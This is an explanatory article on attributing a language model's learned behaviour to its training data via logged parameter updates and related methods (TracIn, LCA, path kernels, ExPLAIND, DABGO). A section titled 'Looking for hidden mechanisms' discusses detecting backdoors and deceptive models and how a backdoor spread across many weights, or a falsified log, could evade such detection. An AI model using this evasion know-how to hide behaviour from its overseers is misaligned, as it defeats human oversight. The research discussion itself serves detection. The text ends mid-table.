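The parameter shift $\Delta_t(z)$ has one entry per weight. In the fifth epoch, for example, a text about "named storms" moved one weight in the third layer by 0.0113. The run used 292,800 texts, counting repeats, and the log of all their shifts took up 882 gigabytes.

The log left out the word embeddings and the matching table at the model's output, which together make up more than nine tenths of its 12.2 million parameters. Both tables have 200 numbers per word for 28,000 words, or about 11 million entries in total. Krzyzanowski puts their size at 784 million parameters, the square of the vocabulary, but that cannot be right for a model this small.

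### From large shifts to words

To make the log readable, Krzyzanowski kept only the 1,000 shifts with the largest absolute value at each training step, about 0.13% of the logged parameters. For each weight, Krzyzanowski then collected the texts behind its remaining shifts and compared their words with those of the whole training set.

Simple rankings of the words failed. The most frequent words were "the" and "of", as in any English text. The words with the highest relative frequency, meaning their frequency in the collected texts divided by their frequency in the training set, were rarities such as "lancet", which occurred four times. A rule with three steps worked better:

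1. Keep the words that occur at least 20 times in the collected texts.
2. Of these, keep the 100 with the highest relative frequency.
3. Of these, choose the three with the highest count.

For one weight in the third layer, Krzyzanowski lists four words, all connected with sport:

| Word | Count | Relative frequency |
|---|---|---|
| federer | 48 | 6.1 |
| slam | 24 | 10.2 |
| finals | 23 | 7.2 |
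| scoring | 22 | 6.6 |

The counts overstate the evidence somewhat. A text is counted again in every epoch in which it causes a large shift, so four occurrences in the articles can become 20 over five epochs. Most mentions of Federer may also come from a single article about the tennis player.

Weights with large shifts often lay in the same column of a matrix, so Krzyzanowski grouped them into neurons and pooled their texts. Part of this clustering follows from the form of the gradient. In a linear layer, the entry in row $r$ and column $c$ is the sum of $\delta_r a_c$ over the tokens, where $a_c$ is an input and $\delta_r$ is the loss gradient at an output. A large input therefore enlarges the shifts in its whole column, whether or not those weights are learning anything in common.

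### Switching off the neurons

To test the chosen words, Krzyzanowski set a neuron's weights to zero (ablation), ran the model on the collected texts again, and checked whether its top prediction changed. For each word, the relevant cases are those in which the model predicted that word before or after the ablation.

| Neuron in the third layer | Chosen word | Relevant cases | Prediction changed |
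|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | war | 232 | 56% |
| 96 | road | 48 | 52% |
| 78 | season | 130 | 13.8% |
| 78 | game | 211 | 13.3% |
| 181 | number | 24 | 75% |

The best-known result concerns neuron 96. Without this neuron, the model typically predicted "war" where it had previously predicted the placeholder for unknown words, so the neuron seems to suppress "war" in these contexts rather than produce it. Predictions of "film" and "brigade", which the rule had not chosen, also changed about as often as those of "war".

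The evidence that neuron 78 is a sports neuron is much weaker. Predictions of "season" changed in only 18 of 130 cases, and predictions of "forces" changed at the same rate. For neuron 181, the rule found "number" but missed "few" and "single", whose predictions changed in 89% and 74% of cases. This neuron probably affects words for quantities in general. The rule's choices matched the changes most closely for neuron 173, where it had chosen 18 of the 28 words whose predictions changed.

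Krzyzanowski reports that the procedure singled out 46 neurons and linked 23 of them to particular words. The accompanying comments describe the link as clear for only four of the 23, and as "light", "partial" or "somewhat clear" for most of the others.

All 23 were in the third layer. But the experiment barely tested the earlier layers, because the published list of neurons includes only three from the first layer and none from the second. A single threshold for the whole network favours layers with large gradients, so choosing the largest shifts within each layer would be a fairer test. The early results were still discouraging. When Krzyzanowski switched off one first-layer neuron, predictions changed for 330 different words, but the rule had chosen only eight of them.

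The method found nothing for attention heads. Zeroing neurons in them usually made the model predict the same token everywhere. Krzyzanowski suggests that counts of single words may be the wrong evidence for these heads, because they work on relationships between words. An investigator could instead pick a behaviour, such as closing a bracket, and study the parameter shifts from texts that contain it, though this would lose the advantage of not needing a hypothesis.

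### Missing controls

Krzyzanowski did not repeat the analysis with randomly chosen neurons, so it is hard to know how many of the 23 links are coincidences. The same words recur across neurons. For instance, the comments on neurons 96 and 135 both list "song", "united", "character" and "most", and four neurons have a link to "season". These words are common in Wikipedia articles, and the last step of the rule favours common words, so it might produce similar ones for randomly chosen neurons.

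The experiment also includes no retraining. An ablation shows what a neuron does in the finished model, but not which texts gave it that role. To test the attribution, an investigator would have to retrain the model without the texts that caused the neuron's large shifts and see whether the neuron still affected "war".

Krzyzanowski argues that the log showed something that activations, the values neurons take as the model runs, did not. The average activation of neuron 96 on "war" was unremarkable compared with other neurons. But Krzyzanowski may have compared the wrong unit, because in PyTorch, the software used, a column of a weight matrix belongs to one of the layer's inputs, whereas a layer's activations usually mean its outputs. Even if the units did match, an investigator could find neurons that affect "war" more simply by switching off each unit in turn. The model has only 1,200 of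 them by Krzyzanowski's count, and this method needs no record of training.

### The same record as TracIn

Each parameter shift is a training gradient multiplied by $-\eta_t/|B_t|$. TracIn multiplies the same gradient by the query's gradient, so its scores follow directly from the log:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=-\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t)^\top\Delta_t(z)$$

In the one-parameter model, the shifts of $+0.4$ and $-0.05$ give TracIn scores of 0.8 and $-0.1$ for a query with the gradient $-2$.

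TracIn weights each shift by how strongly the query's loss depends on that weight, then adds up the results. Parameter-shift attribution records each shift separately, regardless of its effect on any output. Suppose example $u$ shifts two weights by $(0.02, 0.001)$ and example $v$ shifts them by $(0.004, 0.004)$. Example $u$ causes the largest single shift, but for a query with the gradient $(-0.1, -3)$, TracIn scores $u$ at 0.005 and $v$ at 0.0124 because the query's loss depends mostly on the second weight.

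With the initial weights and a complete log, an investigator can reconstruct the model at every step by adding up the shifts. The investigator can then compute TracIn for a query that nobody had thought of during training. Krzyzanowski's log does not allow this because it lacks the embeddings.

A large shift may also leave no trace in the final model. In the news classifier that Yeh and colleagues studied, the individual shifts added up to about 2,500 times the net distance that the weights moved between checkpoints. Ranking shifts by absolute size doesn't distinguish those that lasted from those that the next text cancelled.

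In discussing other methods, Krzyzanowski wrongly describes Koh and Liang's approach as requiring the Hessian throughout training. Influence functions need the Hessian only at the final parameters, and Koh and Liang avoid forming even that matrix. Methods based on unrolled differentiation are the ones that work through the whole training trajectory, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains.

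### Dividing an update among examples

The shares add up exactly to the update under plain SGD, but most training runs add something to plain SGD. Krzyzanowski's run used gradient clipping, which shortens the mini-batch gradient whenever its length exceeds a limit (0.5 in this run). The formula for the shares doesn't account for clipping.

In the one-parameter model, the average gradient of $a$ and $b$ is $-3.5$. Clipping reduces it to $-0.5$, so with a learning rate of 0.1, $\theta$ rises by 0.05 instead of 0.35. Dividing both shares by seven gives 0.057 for $a$ and $-0.007$ for $b$, which again add up to the update. But these shares no longer equal the effects of removal. Without $b$, the average would be $-4$, which clipping would also reduce to $-0.5$, so $\theta$ would still rise by 0.05. Without $a$, $\theta$ would fall by 0.05, a difference of 0.1.

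Momentum, which adds a fading sum of past gradients to each update, spreads an example's contribution over later steps. With a coefficient of 0.9, the contribution is 90% as large at the next step, 81% at the one after, and so on. At a constant learning rate, the total is ten times the first contribution. The contributions of all examples still sum to the full update, but part of every update must be credited in the log to texts from earlier mini-batches.

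Adam has no single correct division. Its first update has the same size as the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, so $a$ and $b$ together raise $\theta$ by 0.1. There are at least four reasonable ways to divide this rise:

| Rule | Share of $a$ | Share of $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Adam's denominator fixed | +0.114 | −0.014 | +0.100 |
| Remove each example from the mini-batch in turn | +0.200 | 0 | +0.200 |
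| Apply Adam to each example alone | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| Take the Shapley value | +0.150 | −0.050 | +0.100 |

Researchers use different rules for different purposes. Ding and colleagues hold Adam's state fixed so that the shares add up. Deng and colleagues want to measure the effect of removing an example, so they take out its gradient before Adam processes it. They point out that subtracting the example's share from the parameters afterwards would give a different result. *dattri-LLM*, a software library for attribution by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), uses the same single-example Adam update as LESS and has to calculate it during training.

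Adam's running averages don't record how the examples in a mini-batch differed because, as *ZEMA* (2026) notes, Adam averages the gradients across the mini-batch before squaring them. Two examples with gradients of 5 and 5 have the same effect on the average squared gradient as two with gradients of 100 and $-90$, since both pairs average 5.

*Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) shows that weight decay in AdamW, which does not come from any example in the mini-batch, does not affect how candidate examples rank at a given checkpoint. Over a long run, however, it gradually erases old shifts, which makes a log harder to interpret. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, only about 41% of a shift remains after 30,000 steps, even if no later example counteracts it.

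### Looking for hidden mechanisms

Because parameter-shift attribution needs neither a query nor a hypothesis, Krzyzanowski hopes it could help find dangerous mechanisms. An attacker can plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger) that no efficient test of the finished model can detect. A deceptive model might also be hard to recognise from its final weights. Such mechanisms might be easier to spot while training updates are building them.

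Krzyzanowski's experiment did not test this, because the model had no backdoor. A log also helps only if the people who run the training keep it honestly. An attacker who controls the run could falsify the log or not make one.

There is also a technical obstacle, which Krzyzanowski acknowledges. A network can represent a concept as a pattern across many neurons, and training can build that pattern through small shifts in all of them. If an update with a total length of 0.02 falls on one weight, that weight shifts by 0.02 and stands out. If the same update spreads evenly over 200 weights, each shifts by only 0.0014, and the threshold may exclude them all. The dot product in TracIn does not depend on the choice of coordinates. A backdoor designed to be hard to detect could well be spread across many weights.

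### The cost of a complete log

Krzyzanowski estimates what it would take to log the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model with 175 billion parameters. The calculation assumes 700 billion tokens in texts of 1,000 tokens each, which makes 700 million texts. At four bytes per parameter, the shifts from one text take 700 gigabytes. The total is

$$175\times10^9\times700\times10^6\times4\ \text{bytes}=4.9\times10^{20}\ \text{bytes}$$

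or 490 exabytes. Krzyzanowski considers this within reach of large databases and a small price for preventing deceptive AI, and notes that compression would reduce it. The arithmetic is correct, but the price is not small. At an assumed two cents per gigabyte per month, storage would cost nearly ten billion dollars a month. Keeping only the largest 0.13% of shifts for each text would still take about two exabytes, if each shift and its position in the model need 12 bytes.

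Computing the shifts can also take a long time. *Recording gradients for each datum in a batch*, a question on the PyTorch forum, describes a small language model trained on mini-batches of 100 texts of 512 tokens each. The questioner ran a separate backward pass for each of the 51,200 tokens, which took about 25 minutes per training step. At that rate, the planned 50,000 steps would have taken about 2.3 years.

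Most of that work is unnecessary because an ordinary backward pass already computes the vectors $a$ and $\delta$ for every token. *ZEMA* explains that normal training code multiplies and sums them over the whole mini-batch at once, so the separate gradient of each text never appears. Software can obtain it by summing over each text separately. *Per-example Gradients*, a 2026 conference paper, reports that some calculations with such gradients now need almost no extra time or memory.

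Liu and colleagues' library captures $a$ and $\delta$ from existing training code without changing it. For a text of $T$ tokens and a matrix with $N_i$ inputs and $N_o$ outputs, storing these vectors takes $T(N_i+N_o)$ numbers instead of $N_iN_o$. In Krzyzanowski's model, that would be 14,000 numbers instead of 40,000 for each MLP matrix. This format suits parameter-shift attribution because we can still recover the exact gradient of any single weight. The saving is larger in wide models. For a model of GPT-3's size and texts of 1,000 tokens, it would be roughly eightfold, but even so the records would take up about 60 exabytes, down from 490.

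The library can also keep a random selection of weights, which Liu and colleagues call a mask. Each entry in a mask corresponds to a single weight, so masks work with Adam, which scales every parameter separately. Liu and colleagues used masks of 512 and 8,192 entries per layer to estimate the effects of removing training texts from single steps, and the larger masks were more accurate on all three language models they tested. A random selection can be enough to estimate a dot product, but it is a poor way to search for outliers because it leaves out most weights. In a GPT-2 matrix with 2.4 million weights, a mask of 8,192 entries has about a 1 in 290 chance of including any particular weight.

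### Traceprop: small sketches that lose the weights

*Traceprop*, by Amit Nautiyal, reduces the overhead much further. It records $a$ and $\delta$ during the backward pass, projects them with small random matrices as LoGra does, and stores only the result, called a sketch. It collects the statistics for a K-FAC curvature correction at the same time, so it needs no second pass over the data.

Nautiyal tested it on the Pythia language models during LoRA fine-tuning. The table compares the added training time with that of LogIX, the software for LoGra, in its fastest configuration:

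| Model | Traceprop | LogIX |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 11.3% | 27.0% |

Pythia-1B had 34 tracked matrices, so an eight-by-eight sketch for each makes 2,176 numbers per text. At that size, sketches of 700 million texts would fit in about six terabytes, though a model like GPT-3 has more matrices to track.

Like other random projections, these sketches preserve dot products on average. They do not preserve the shifts of single weights, because each number in a sketch mixes contributions from the whole matrix. If one weight's gradient is estimated from $k$ random combinations, the typical error is the length of the full gradient divided by $\sqrt k$. A gradient with a million entries of equal size is 1,000 times as long as one entry. Even with $k=10{,}000$, the error is then ten times the size of the entry, so only an extreme outlier would stand out. Traceprop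 therefore makes it practical to estimate which texts affected an output, but it can't reliably identify the texts that moved neuron 96.

On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.641, compared with 0.639 for LogIX, which Nautiyal treats as a tie. In a single fine-tuning run of GPT-2, gradients summed over training had a higher LDS than gradients from the final model, 0.174 against 0.097 with TRAK's formula. The uncertainty was about 0.06, so this is at most weak evidence that a record of training contains information that the final model lacks.

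Nautiyal also reports several negative results. When Pythia-160M was fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, no method had an LDS above about 0.07, and the differences between methods were within the noise. Nautiyal suggests that a pretrained model depends so little on any one fine-tuning example that there is hardly any effect to find.

In a search for wrong labels, self-influence ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 79.5% of the time. Ranking by gradient length gave the same result, because this form of self-influence is the squared gradient length. Adding a curvature correction lowered the figure to 78.1%. Ranking by loss gave 70.5%.

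The search for planted backdoors is more relevant to Krzyzanowski's hopes. In that search, comparing the model's internal representations worked better than every gradient-based score. Nautiyal omits the exact figures because the run failed one of its checks. The search also tested an obvious trigger, not a backdoor designed to escape detection, and the scores were dot products, not shifts of single weights.

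### Work since 2023

Krzyzanowski planned to extend the method to larger models and more complex mechanisms. The proposal, *scaling training process transparency*, on the research-funding website Manifund, describes a project of 50 to 60 training runs. The first target was induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. Krzyzanowski had already reproduced their formation and wanted to identify the training data responsible. The proposal also mentions unpublished results on how attention heads match brackets.

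Soon afterwards, Krzyzanowski reported an engineering bottleneck in scaling the approach. According to a later update on Manifund, the next work was on sparse autoencoders, which are used to find interpretable features in a finished model's activations. In 2024, Krzyzanowski planned to use the grant to study "sleeper agents", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in response to a trigger. The plan was to track how the trigger and the bad behaviour develop during fine-tuning, which is much closer to the original safety argument than finding a neuron for "war". No replication of the 2023 experiment appears to have been published.

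## Other measures built from parameter updates

A log of parameter shifts has three axes: the training example, the weight that it moved and the training step. A query adds a fourth. If $\Delta_{t,i}(z)$ is the shift that example $z$ caused in weight $i$ at step $t$, then

$$\frac{\partial\ell(q,\theta_t)}{\partial\theta_i}\,\Delta_{t,i}(z)$$

estimates how much this one shift changed the loss on query $q$. In principle, an investigator could fill a table with one such entry for every combination of example, weight, step and query. Most methods that use training updates keep some axes of this table and add up the entries along the others.

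In the previous section, example $u$ shifted two weights by $(0.02, 0.001)$, example $v$ shifted them by $(0.004, 0.004)$, and the query's gradient was $(-0.1, -3)$. The entries are:

| | First weight | Second weight | Both weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ | −0.0020 | −0.0030 | −0.0050 |
| $v$ | −0.0004 | −0.0120 | −0.0124 |
| Both examples | −0.0024 | −0.0150 | −0.0174 |

Adding up each row gives the TracIn scores with the sign reversed. Adding up each column shows instead that most of the fall in loss came through the second weight. The same choice distinguishes the methods below:

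| Method | Example | Weight | Step | Query | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter-shift attribution | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | None | Which texts moved this weight? |
| TracIn | Keeps | Sums | Sums | Keeps | Which texts lowered the loss on this query? |
| Loss Change Allocation | Sums | Keeps | Keeps | Whole training set | Which weights lowered the training loss, and when? |
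| Path kernels | Keeps | Sums | Sums | Keeps | Which texts changed this output? |
| ExPLAIND | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps | Any of these |
| Distance to the final weights | Keeps | Sums | Keeps | None | Which texts moved the model towards its final weights, and when? |

### Loss Change Allocation

Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, divided each change in the training loss among the weights. With $L$ for the loss on the whole training set, weight $i$ receives

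$$A_{t,i}=\frac{\partial L(\theta_t)}{\partial\theta_i}\,(\theta_{t+1,i}-\theta_{t,i})$$

at step $t$. A negative value means that the weight's movement lowered the loss.

This first-order estimate can be badly wrong because the gradient changes during the step. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, the summed values overstated the fall in loss by 1,190%. Lan and colleagues therefore used Simpson's rule, which averages the gradients at the start, midpoint and end of the step with weights of 1, 4 and 1. This reduced the error to 0.03%, with shorter intervals where necessary. TracIn relies on the same first-order expansion, so its scores may also add up to far more than the actual fall in loss, even if they rank the examples well.

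At a typical step, only 50% to 58% of the weights that affected the loss moved in a direction that lowered it. In the ResNet, a weight reversed direction every 6.7 steps on average. If nearly half of all movements raise the loss, the largest shifts in a training log probably include many that made the model worse. Learning also tended to peak at the same steps in different layers. In a three-layer network on MNIST, all three layers peaked together 9.4 times on average, compared with 0.4 times when their timing was randomly shifted by a step or two.

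On average over ten runs, the first and last layers of the ResNet raised the loss over the whole of training. Freezing the last layer at its random starting weights lowered the final training loss. Freezing the first layer did not, because the other layers then reduced the loss by less. Lan and colleagues suspected that the last layer was reacting too late, since a momentum of 0.9 makes an update depend on gradients that are nine steps old on average. When they lowered the momentum for this layer alone, it began to reduce the loss, but the neighbouring layers eventually began to raise the loss. A layer's allocation therefore describes its part in one run and doesn't predict what would happen if the layer were frozen.

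The method needs the gradient of the full training set at every step, and Lan and colleagues applied it only to small image classifiers.

### Path kernels

Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, divided up the model's output instead of its loss. A kernel machine predicts by comparing a query $x$ with every training example $x_i$:

$$f(x)=b+\sum_i a_i\,K(x,x_i)$$

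The kernel $K$ measures similarity, and the coefficients $a_i$ set how much each example counts.

Suppose that gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, so that the weights follow a smooth path. If $\ell_i'$ is the derivative of example $i$'s loss with respect to the model's output on it, the weights move at the rate $-\sum_i\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$. By the chain rule, the output on $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla f(x)$ times this movement. Adding up the changes over training gives

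$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\sum_i\int_0^T\ell_i'\;\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x_i)\,dt$$

Since $\ell_i'\,\nabla f(x_i)$ is the loss gradient of example $i$, each integral is the limit of a TracIn sum as the step size goes to zero, with the model's output in place of the query's loss. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (2026) notes that a learning-rate schedule only adds a factor inside the integral.

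Domingos defined the path kernel as $K(x,x_i)=\int\nabla f(x)^\top\nabla f(x_i)\,dt$ and took $a_i$ to be an average of $-\ell_i'$ along the path. He described a network's weights as a "superposition of the training examples" and questioned whether deep learning discovers new representations. The theorem supports this view less than it may seem to, because the gradients in the kernel change as the network learns, so the kernel itself can incorporate learned representations. The coefficients also depend on the query, unlike in an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, found this dependence hard to interpret and preferred to leave the integral as it is, in which case the *rate of change* of the output at each moment is exactly a kernel machine.

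*An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) derives an exact version for the finite steps of real training. During one step, the weights move in a straight line from $\theta_s$ to $\theta_{s+1}$. The training gradients stay fixed, because the optimizer computed them at the start of the step, but the query's gradient changes along the line. Averaging the query's gradient over the line and multiplying this average by each example's shift gives shares that add up exactly to the change in output.

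The same correction works for a loss. In the one-parameter model, it divides the fall in the query's loss exactly as the second-order In-Run Data Shapley values do, because the query's gradient changes at a constant rate along the step. On MNIST, Bell and colleagues closely reproduced the network's predictions by averaging the query's gradient over 200 points along each step, whereas using the gradient at a single point gave predictions that did not match.

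They also made the coefficients independent of the query for classifiers that output log-probabilities. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, so its derivative with respect to that output is always −1. However, the initial model must give the same output for every input, and an example's features depend on whether it is a training example or a query.

### ExPLAIND: keeping all four axes

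Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *ExPLAIND*, extended the exact path kernel to AdamW and kept every entry of the four-axis table. Their formula for the final output on a query is

$$f_{\theta_T}(q)=f_{\theta_0}(q)-\sum_{s=0}^{T-1}\bar g_s(q)^\top\Big[\sum_z u_s(z)+\eta_s\lambda\theta_s\Big]$$

where $\bar g_s(q)$ is the gradient of the output, averaged along the straight line of step $s$. The term $\eta_s\lambda\theta_s$ is the weight decay, which belongs to no example. The contribution of example $z$ to the step is

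$$u_s(z)=\frac{\eta_s(1-\beta_1)}{1-\beta_1^{s+1}}\sum_{i\le s:\;z\in B_i}\beta_1^{s-i}\,\frac{\nabla\ell(z,\theta_i)}{|B_i|\,(\sqrt{\hat v_s}+\epsilon)}$$

An example therefore keeps receiving credit after its own step, as with momentum. The formula divides an Adam update using the rule from the previous section that holds the denominator fixed, so the shares add up exactly.

Multiplying the vectors entry by entry, without summing, gives the influence of one example through one weight at one step on one query. A full table of these values is impractical for all but tiny models. Krzyzanowski's log took up 882 gigabytes even without a query axis. Eichin and colleagues therefore decide in advance which sums they need. To study layers, for instance, they add up the training gradients before multiplying by the query's gradient.

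They checked the formula on three small networks. When they averaged the gradient over 100 points per step, it reproduced every classification. With ten points, it reproduced only 75% of a transformer's predictions. In another test, they set all but the highest-scoring weights of an image classifier to zero, leaving the output layer unchanged. The pruned classifier was about as accurate as one produced by an established method that retrains the network repeatedly, and its outputs were closer to the original model's.

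The main experiment concerned grokking, in which a model memorises its training data and only much later learns to handle new cases. Eichin and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 4,000 additions modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The model had memorised the training set by about step 800, but its accuracy on new sums was still near zero. By step 1,939 it solved all the new sums.

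The scores suggest that the output layer had the most influence during memorisation, that the attention and MLP layers peaked next, and that the word embeddings and weight decay later gained relative influence. Eichin and colleagues concluded that the middle layers first developed a general way of representing the numbers, and that the outer layers then adapted to it. When the scores were broken down by example, an example's influence on a query came to vary in a regular cycle with the difference between their answers.

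To test the conclusion about layers, they copied the attention layer and the first MLP matrix from the finished model into a new one, with random weights everywhere else. The new model generalised within 200 steps and skipped the memorisation phase. This is good evidence that the copied layers contained what the model needed to generalise, but the experiment did not test which training examples had shaped those layers.

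Eichin and colleagues also studied EuroLLM-1.7B, a multilingual language model, at 37 checkpoints. They simulated one training step on a fresh batch at each checkpoint and divided the resulting change in loss among the weights. MLP layers contributed most of the improvement until about step 60,000, after which attention layers became more important. The formula reproduced the simulated changes almost perfectly, but the simulation doesn't recover the thousands of real updates between checkpoints.

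Scores that account exactly for one training run can still predict the results of retraining poorly. For a cat-and-dog classifier, the per-example scores had a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for both TracIn and TRAK. On MNIST, TRAK did better than the per-example scores except at predicting the effect of removing single examples. Eichin and colleagues state that their scores are not causal. Removing an example would change all the later gradients, but the formula uses the gradients from the original run.

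### Distance to the final weights

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measure how much an example's update reduces the squared distance to the final weights, $S_t=\|\theta_T-\theta_t\|^2$. They use the final weights instead of a query, arguing that no set of test questions represents everything a language model learns in pretraining.

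If the update at step $t$ is $\Delta_t$, the remaining difference changes from $\theta_T-\theta_t$ to $\theta_T-\theta_t-\Delta_t$. Expanding the square gives

$$S_t-S_{t+1}=2\,\Delta_t^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\|\Delta_t\|^2$$

The first term is large when the update points towards the final weights, and the second penalises long updates. Under SGD, $\Delta_t$ is a sum of one share $\Delta_t(z)$ per example, so the reduction also splits into one part per example:

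$$\mathrm{Cont}_t(z)=2\,\Delta_t(z)^\top(\theta_T-\theta_t)-\Delta_t(z)^\top\Delta_t$$

In the one-parameter model, $\theta$ moved from 1 to 1.35 on $a$ and $b$, then back to 1.035 on $c$. Relative to this endpoint, the contributions are −0.112 for $a$, 0.014 for $b$ and 0.099 for $c$. Example $a$ counts as an opponent because it moved $\theta$ away from where training ended. But $a$ has a TracIn score of 0.8 for the query with $y=3$, because the update on $a$ lowered the loss on that query.

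Public models rarely come with the weights from every step, so Nishida and colleagues use consecutive checkpoints $\theta_c$ and $\theta_{c'}$. They compute the example's share at $\theta_c$ and replace the single update $\Delta_t$ with the whole movement between the checkpoints. That looks drastic when the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, but the resulting formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{Cont}(z)\approx2\,\Delta_c(z)^\top\left(\theta_T-\frac{\theta_c+\theta_{c'}}2\right)$$

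It measures whether the example pushes the model from the midpoint of the two checkpoints towards the final weights. This is a reasonable estimate of the example's effect at a typical step between the checkpoints.

They applied this to 18 training runs with 154 checkpoints each. Six were of Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and the other twelve repeated two smaller sizes with different starting weights or data orders. Each example was a sequence of 2,048 tokens from the model's training data.

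In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Opponents made up 0–1% of examples for most of the first 70,000 steps, about 6% around step 90,000 and 8–10% near the end. Near the end of training, the weights are already close to their final values, so random variation in an update may be enough to turn it away from them. The late opponents therefore did not necessarily harm the model.

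The types of influential text also changed during training. Nishida and colleagues sampled equal numbers of examples from 26 subject areas and examined those with the highest and lowest 5% of contributions. Texts on science and computing were common in the lowest group during the first half of training. Later they became less common there and more common in the highest group, while literature became more common in the lowest. Texts that a larger model predicted poorly contributed most in the middle of training.

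This shift from literature to STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) varied with model size. The lowest group changed similarly in all models with at least 410 million parameters, but in the two smallest models its share of STEM texts rose towards the end. The highest group showed no single trend across the six sizes. The patterns were mostly stable across repeat runs, except for one where training failed.

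To test the checkpoint estimate, the researchers retrained the 70-million-parameter model over three intervals and saved a checkpoint at every step. The estimates' correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 for the interval starting at step 1,000, 0.81 for the one starting at step 10,000 and 0.95 for the one starting at step 100,000. The estimates are therefore least reliable at the start of training, and nobody has checked them on the larger models, where the shift to STEM appeared. Even the "exact" values are calculated as if training used SGD, whereas Pythia was trained with Adam.

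The scores also depend on where training stops. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, Nishida and colleagues replaced the final weights with earlier checkpoints and compared the rankings:

| Reference checkpoint | Rank correlation with original scores | Overlap of top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Step 30,000 | −0.55 | 6% |
| Step 70,000 | −0.17 | 32% |
| Step 120,000 | 0.57 | 68% |
| Step 140,000 | 0.997 | 97% |

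The negative correlations are partly inevitable because four of the five scored intervals came after step 30,000, when moving towards the final weights usually means moving away from the checkpoint at that step.

### Weight distance and behaviour

The distance between two models' weights is an unreliable measure of how differently the models behave. Suppose a network multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, and its final weights are $(2,2)$. The weights $(1,4)$ give the same outputs, even though their squared distance from the final weights is 5. The weights $(2,1.5)$ are at a squared distance of only 0.25, but their outputs are a quarter lower. Bell and colleagues point out that neural networks have a continuous range of weight settings that give the same outputs.

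The measure also counts movement in a flat direction, where the loss hardly changes, as much as movement in a steep one. So an example could make a large contribution without noticeably improving any prediction. Nishida and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest comparing the models' predictions instead, which would take much more computation.

Nishida and colleagues also scored the same training examples with TracIn, using held-out texts from four subject areas as queries. The results depended heavily on the subject and did not consistently show the shift from literature to STEM. The two methods measure different things, so this doesn't refute the weight-distance result, but it does mean that the shift is not yet evidence about what the model could do at each stage. Some developers already add more mathematics and code late in pretraining, and Nishida and colleagues see their results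 as supporting this practice. Testing it would require training models on different mixtures, which they did not do.

### Imprints of training examples

An investigator with no record of training can make new updates to the finished model. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference*, continue training from the final weights $\theta^*$ twice for each example $z$, once with slightly more weight on $z$ and once with slightly less. They store the two resulting movements, $\Delta^+$ and $\Delta^-$, as an "influence imprint". For any later query, the score is

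$$s(z,q)=\frac{F(q,\theta^*+\Delta^+)-F(q,\theta^*+\Delta^-)}{2\varepsilon/n}$$

where $F$ is the behaviour of interest, $\varepsilon$ is the relative change in weight and $n$ is the number of training examples. This takes two ordinary runs of the model and no gradients for the query.

One step corresponds to a gradient dot product, and many steps with damping approach a damped influence function, as in the further training that Wei and colleagues studied. The imprint is therefore another way to compute an influence function, and it has the same limits when used to predict the effect of retraining.

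Ma and Nyarko tested the method on a digit classifier with 110,000 parameters. Accuracy rose for about the first 200 steps and then levelled off. The method's LDS reached 0.49, at least as high as that of any other method in their comparison. Its correlation with leave-one-out retraining was the highest, but at 0.02 it was practically zero.

An imprint is as large as the model. For a model with a billion parameters at four bytes each, storing just one movement for each of a million documents would take four petabytes, and each query would require two million runs of the model. Ma and Nyarko have in mind a few data sources, such as a newspaper to which a developer owes royalties. One imprint per source would be manageable, but they have not tested the method on a language model.

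### Training on the query

In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the procedure with DABGO, a method that trains the finished model on the query and measures how the losses on the training examples change. Influence functions give the same score when the query and the training example are swapped, and Ko and colleagues (2024) proposed that real influence is roughly symmetric too.

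DABGO makes two copies of the model. Ten steps of gradient descent make the query more likely in one copy, and ten steps of gradient ascent make it less likely in the other. Each step divides the gradient by $F$, the diagonal of a curvature matrix built from squared training gradients. If $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$ are the weights after ascent and descent, and the total movement is small and proportional to $\delta$, then

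$$\ell(z,\theta_+)-\ell(z,\theta_-)\approx2\delta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)^\top F^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta^*)$$

This is an influence score with a simple curvature correction, but once $F$ is available, it can be computed without gradients for individual training examples. DABGO ranks examples by the score's absolute value, so the ranking doesn't distinguish examples that made the output more likely from those that made it less likely.

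Berdoz and colleagues trained two small GPT-2-style models from scratch, one on Wikipedia abstracts and one on novels and other books from Project Gutenberg. As a test, they took one training step on the highest-ranked examples and measured the percentage change, in either direction, in the probability of the query's text:

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Gutenberg, top 1 | Gutenberg, top 20 |
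|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| Word overlap (BM25) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Text similarity (Gecko) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
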